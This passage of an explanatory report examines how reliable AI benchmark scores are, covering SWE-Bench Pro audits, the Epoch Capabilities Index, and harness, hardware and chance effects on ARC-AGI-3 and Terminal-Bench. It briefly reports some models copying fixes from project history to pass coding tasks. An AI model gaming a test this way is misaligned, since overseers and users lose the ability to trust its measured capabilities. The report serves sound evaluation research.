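Repairs may come too late. Verified was itself a repair, with three developers checking each task, but it was in standard use for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit. Other organisations relied on Pro before its faults were public. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), charts progress on the benchmark since GPT-4o. CAIS checked its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4. That was sensible, but reproducing a score doesn't reveal faults in the tests themselves, such as a requirement for the wrong number of spaces.

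Some delay is probably unavoidable with this kind of audit. Auditors use failures to decide which tasks to check, and a failure isn't suspicious until models are good enough that they should have succeeded. Checking failures also doesn't uncover tasks that agents pass for the wrong reasons.

The companies also have a conflict of interest, because they audit tests on which they compete. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, at a convenient time. In Anthropic's April table, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% on Pro, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 and behind only Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. By June, Fable 5 was at 80% and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 was at 58.6%.

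Still, OpenAI seems to have had good grounds. Artificial Analysis had already independently removed Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models were copying fixes from the project history, The Decoder reports. It replaced Pro with a test called DeepSWE. GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's Codex harness, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8, which had 73 in Anthropic's Claude Code. A company therefore has a lot to gain from deciding when a test is too broken to use, since replacing one test can change the ranking of the leading agents.

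Grading errors are more serious in safety work, where a grader that rejects good answers makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks as "rule-out" tests, on the reasoning that a model that failed them probably lacked the skills to speed up AI research dramatically. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had passed the top human threshold on all but one of the tasks, and that the company no longer relied on them for this judgement. It now looks at mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses of the model, internal measures of research speed that are mostly unpublished, and an index that combines many benchmarks.

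### Do separate benchmarks agree?

Anthropic adapted that index from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges 41 benchmarks into one scale. The idea, as Epoch AI explains it, is to work out how hard each benchmark is from the models that have taken several of them. Epoch AI then fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones can still separate the models, so the scale outlasts any single test.

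This only makes sense if benchmarks broadly agree, and they do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means no relationship. For pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68. A fault like the one in pylint-4551 affects a single benchmark, so it can't explain why scores on dozens of others also rise.

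The agreement is less impressive than it looks, though. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and many of the models were released years apart. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. A shared fault could also raise many scores together, for instance if developers trained on material that resembled all the popular tests.

Even if the benchmarks had no faults, it would be unclear what common factor lies behind their scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension accounts for about half of the variation in scores. That could reflect one general ability that improves performance on everything. Or developers could be working separately on each skill that customers want, in which case the scores would rise together but be a poor guide to performance on tasks that nobody has trained for. The post finds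 slight evidence for the second explanation in a smaller pattern, which it calls "Claudiness". Claude models tended to be relatively good at agent tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's priorities.

Anthropic uses its version of the index to judge whether progress is accelerating, as well as to rank models. Mythos 5 scores 161.29 and the best version of Mythos Preview scores 158.91. Both are above the older trend by a similar amount, and Anthropic concludes that progress is not accelerating further. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.32 to 165.39. Anthropic calculated it by repeatedly leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks. This method shows how much the score depends on the choice of benchmarks, but it wouldn't reveal contamination that affected most of them.

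A claim about acceleration also requires a one-point gain to represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. If he is right, the index is weaker evidence that the pace of improvement has stayed the same than that Mythos 5 is more capable than earlier models.

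## Can scores from different companies be compared?

Even if a benchmark had no broken tasks, two companies could test the same model on it and get different scores, because the harness, the hardware and luck all affect the result. The harness usually matters most. Changing the harness moved one model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, while Anthropic moved a Terminal-Bench score by 6 points by changing only the hardware settings. Luck typically moves the score of a single run on SWE-bench Verified by a point or two. A 20-point gap between two companies' scores can therefore come entirely from the harness, and a two-point gap can come from any of the three.

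### What the ARC-AGI-3 harness threw away

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official test on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. The result puzzled OpenAI because the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

Sol reasons privately before each move, and the harness deleted this reasoning as soon as Sol had moved. Sol still had a list of its moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game Sol lost the record of its early moves as well.

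OpenAI wrote its own harness, which used two settings from its API. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next. Compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long, so the model keeps a shorter record of its early discoveries. With both settings on, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

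The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5's score appears to come from the semi-private set, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished and uses for its official leaderboard. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one, so the choice of set can change a score a lot.

### Astra's two scores

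ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model keep notes. The "Provider Adapter" also retains reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when reasoning effort was set to "none".

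Many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW acknowledges that its coverage did too. Those scores came from different harnesses as well as different models. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

This comparison is closer to like for like, though not perfect. Each score comes from a single run. ARC Prize's testing policy limits spending to $10,000 per run, but every Astra run in its results cost more than that. It's unclear whether Sol had the same budget.

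Sol's semi-private score with the adapter is missing. If the two settings tripled Sol's score there, as they did on the public games, it would be about 22%. Astra would still be far ahead, so the improvement is real with either harness, but the misleading comparison makes it look bigger.

### Test the product or test the model?

OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people use a model. It trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, and ChatGPT and Codex use both. OpenAI stands to gain from this argument, but any API customer can turn on the same settings.

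ARC Prize wants to compare models under the same conditions, and it believes a future AI with human-level general ability should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface. It originally kept custom harnesses off the official leaderboard to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the harness. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University that supports this concern. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

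That result is a good reason to exclude harnesses built for particular games, but a weak argument against compaction, which OpenAI developed for long conversations of every kind. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, made roughly this distinction in his reply to OpenAI, rejecting harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepting general settings available to all API users. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he thought acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

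The harnesses he rejected can have an even larger effect. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes one that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way. Part of that score came from rerunning games: the team repeated every game that scored below 80, this time at a higher effort level, and kept the better result.

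ARC Prize decided in September to publish results from both the standard harness and the adapter, and the latest scores show why both are needed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives most of the scores below. The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label scores by harness, but this score is too high to be the model's standard score.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
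|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads on the standard scores and Astra on the adapter scores. The adapter adds about 17 points for Fable, 30 for Astra and 48 for Argon, so an identical interface handicaps some models more than others, which supports OpenAI's complaint. But the adapter scores are so close to 100% that they barely separate the models, while the standard scores still do.

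### The same problem on Terminal-Bench

Harnesses also make a large difference on ordinary command-line work. On the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5's scores span 15 points across four harnesses, and Claude Haiku 4.5's span 22 points across two. Gemini 3 Pro's span only 4 points across four harnesses. Most of these spans are much larger than the gaps between neighbouring agents near the top of the leaderboard, where the agents ranked 5 to 13 all score between 62% and 67%.

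Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* has scores for several models both in their makers' own harnesses (Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) and in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own:

| Model | Maker's harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.1% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.1% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1% | 70.7% |

Gemini comes last in the first column, 10 points behind GPT-5.4, and first in the second, 16 points ahead of it. Snorkel AI's leaderboard also lists a lower Terminus 2 score for Gemini, 65.6%, which would still be 11 points above GPT-5.4's.

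A launch table that uses each company's own best figure compares products, meaning models together with the software they run in. That is reasonable for someone choosing between Codex and Claude Code, but someone who plans to put the model in different software can't rely on the table's ranking.

### Hardware

An agent installs packages, compiles code and runs tests, so it needs memory and processing power. Anthropic found that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* attributes this to how the company enforced memory limits. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit, and the system kills any container that exceeds its limit. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure for each task, so a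 brief spike in memory use could end a trial. The official leaderboard's provider tolerated such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strictly enforcing the recommended amounts to setting no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points.

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources reduced errors to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance would explain. Most of the agents that crashed had been heading for a wrong answer anyway. With even more resources, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points and the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of that rise must have come from agents solving tasks they previously could not.

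This happens, for example, in a task that involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. With tight limits, the container runs out of memory before the agent starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Tight and generous limits therefore test different abilities, both worth testing, because tight limits favor agents that use little memory while generous ones let agents succeed with heavier tools.

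The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of them ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic saw the same pattern on several Claude models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. It has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because its API slows down when traffic is heavy, though it hasn't measured this.

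Anthropic advises doubting any leaderboard lead of less than 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. Moderate changes in resources moved its Terminal-Bench score by just under 2 points, and it estimates that ordinary sampling error adds another 1 to 2 points. By this standard, the 0.2-point spread between Astra, Opus 5 and Fable 5 in OpenAI's FrontierCode row is too small to show which model is better.

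### How Terminal-Bench responded

Version 2.1 of the benchmark has since fixed 28 of its 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Eight had resource limits too low for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Nine depended on outside software that had changed since the benchmark came out, and others had instructions that didn't match their tests.

The repairs helped some agents much more than others. Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points in Claude Code but only 0.9 in Terminus 2. Before the repairs, it scored about 5 points higher in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code, and afterwards it scored about 6 points lower. Faulty tasks and tight limits can therefore distort comparisons between harnesses, as well as lower every agent's score.

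For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's calibration method. The maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than they should need, then chose lower settings that didn't affect the results. They also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, devised the method and ran the calibration experiments.

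The maintainers also removed eight tasks, including two that all the latest models solved every time and two with public solutions, and fixed 19 others. Old results no longer apply after such changes, so the maintainers introduced a rule for numbering versions. If the first number changes, testers must run the agents again. If the second changes, they only have to regrade the saved work, and if the third changes, the old scores stand.

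Scores from different major versions of a benchmark are not directly comparable. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 as the leader on version 3.0 with 42.7% and Opus 5.5 as the leader on version 4.0 with 64.8%. Some of that 22-point rise comes from a better model and some from a different test, but the two scores alone are not enough to work out how much comes from each.

### Chance

If an agent tries each of 89 tasks five times, as on Terminal-Bench, and succeeds in 65% of the trials, the uncertainty in that score depends on how similar the five results on the same task tend to be. This within-task correlation is 0 if every task is equally hard for the agent and 1 if repeating a task never changes the result. It is usually between 0.5 and 0.8 on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, so this example uses 0.65.

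With pass rate p, correlation r, T tasks and k trials per task, there are three standard errors that someone might calculate:

- For repeated runs on the same tasks: √(p(1 − p)(1 − r) / (Tk)) = 1.3 points.
- If all 445 trials were independent: √(p(1 − p) / (Tk)) = 2.3 points.
- For performance on similar tasks in general: √(p(1 − p)(r + (1 − r)/k) / T) = 4.3 points.

The 1.3-point figure is the right one for estimating how much the score would change if the company ran the same test again. Most readers care about tasks that aren't in the benchmark, and for those the uncertainty is 4.3 points. The 2.3-point figure is wrong for both purposes, because five attempts at one task provide less information than attempts at five different tasks. Even unlimited trials would only reduce the uncertainty from 4.3 to 4.1 points, because there would still be only 89 tasks.

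Comparisons between two agents are more precise than this suggests if both attempt the same tasks. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores, so part of the error cancels. If each agent has a standard error of 4.3 points and they took separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 6.1 points. If they took the same tasks and their results had a correlation of 0.7 across tasks, the standard error of the difference would fall to 3.3 points. A lead would still have to be about 6.5 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

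A smaller lead, about 3.7 points, is enough for someone who only wants to know which agent is better on these exact 89 tasks. Anthropic's 3-point threshold is lower than that, even though this calculation assumes identical hardware, so it is too lenient for a typical Terminal-Bench result based on five trials per task. On the version 2.0 leaderboard, 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbouring agents are too close to tell apart once the calculation accounts for the choice of tasks.

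*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on how much scores vary between repeated runs. The study tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, with two harnesses and two randomness settings. It ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points.

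Runs still differed with randomness turned off. At temperature 0, a model should always pick the most likely next token, but rounding and the way servers group requests can still change the choice. In one pair of runs at this setting, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens while working on a bug in Django, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

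Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that testers need about nine runs per agent to reliably detect a 2-point improvement, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. By the same formula, the five runs that Anthropic and Google often average are enough to detect a difference of about 2.7 points. ARC Prize uses one run, which is probably why Astra did slightly better with the adapter at high effort (99.9%) than at maximum effort (98.6%). The leading models' scores on SWE-bench Verified may vary less between runs because they are close to 100%.

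The experiment also measured how consistently agents succeed at the same task. One model solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved about 88% at least once and about 0.5% on all five attempts. The model was therefore much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

Repeated runs can't correct for a difference in harness, though. Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, averaged 63.5% over ten runs in a minimal harness that the researchers wrote. In R2E-Gym, a harness with more features, it averaged 34.9%. The standard deviations were only 1.1 and 1.5 points, too small for variation between runs to explain a gap of almost 29 points.
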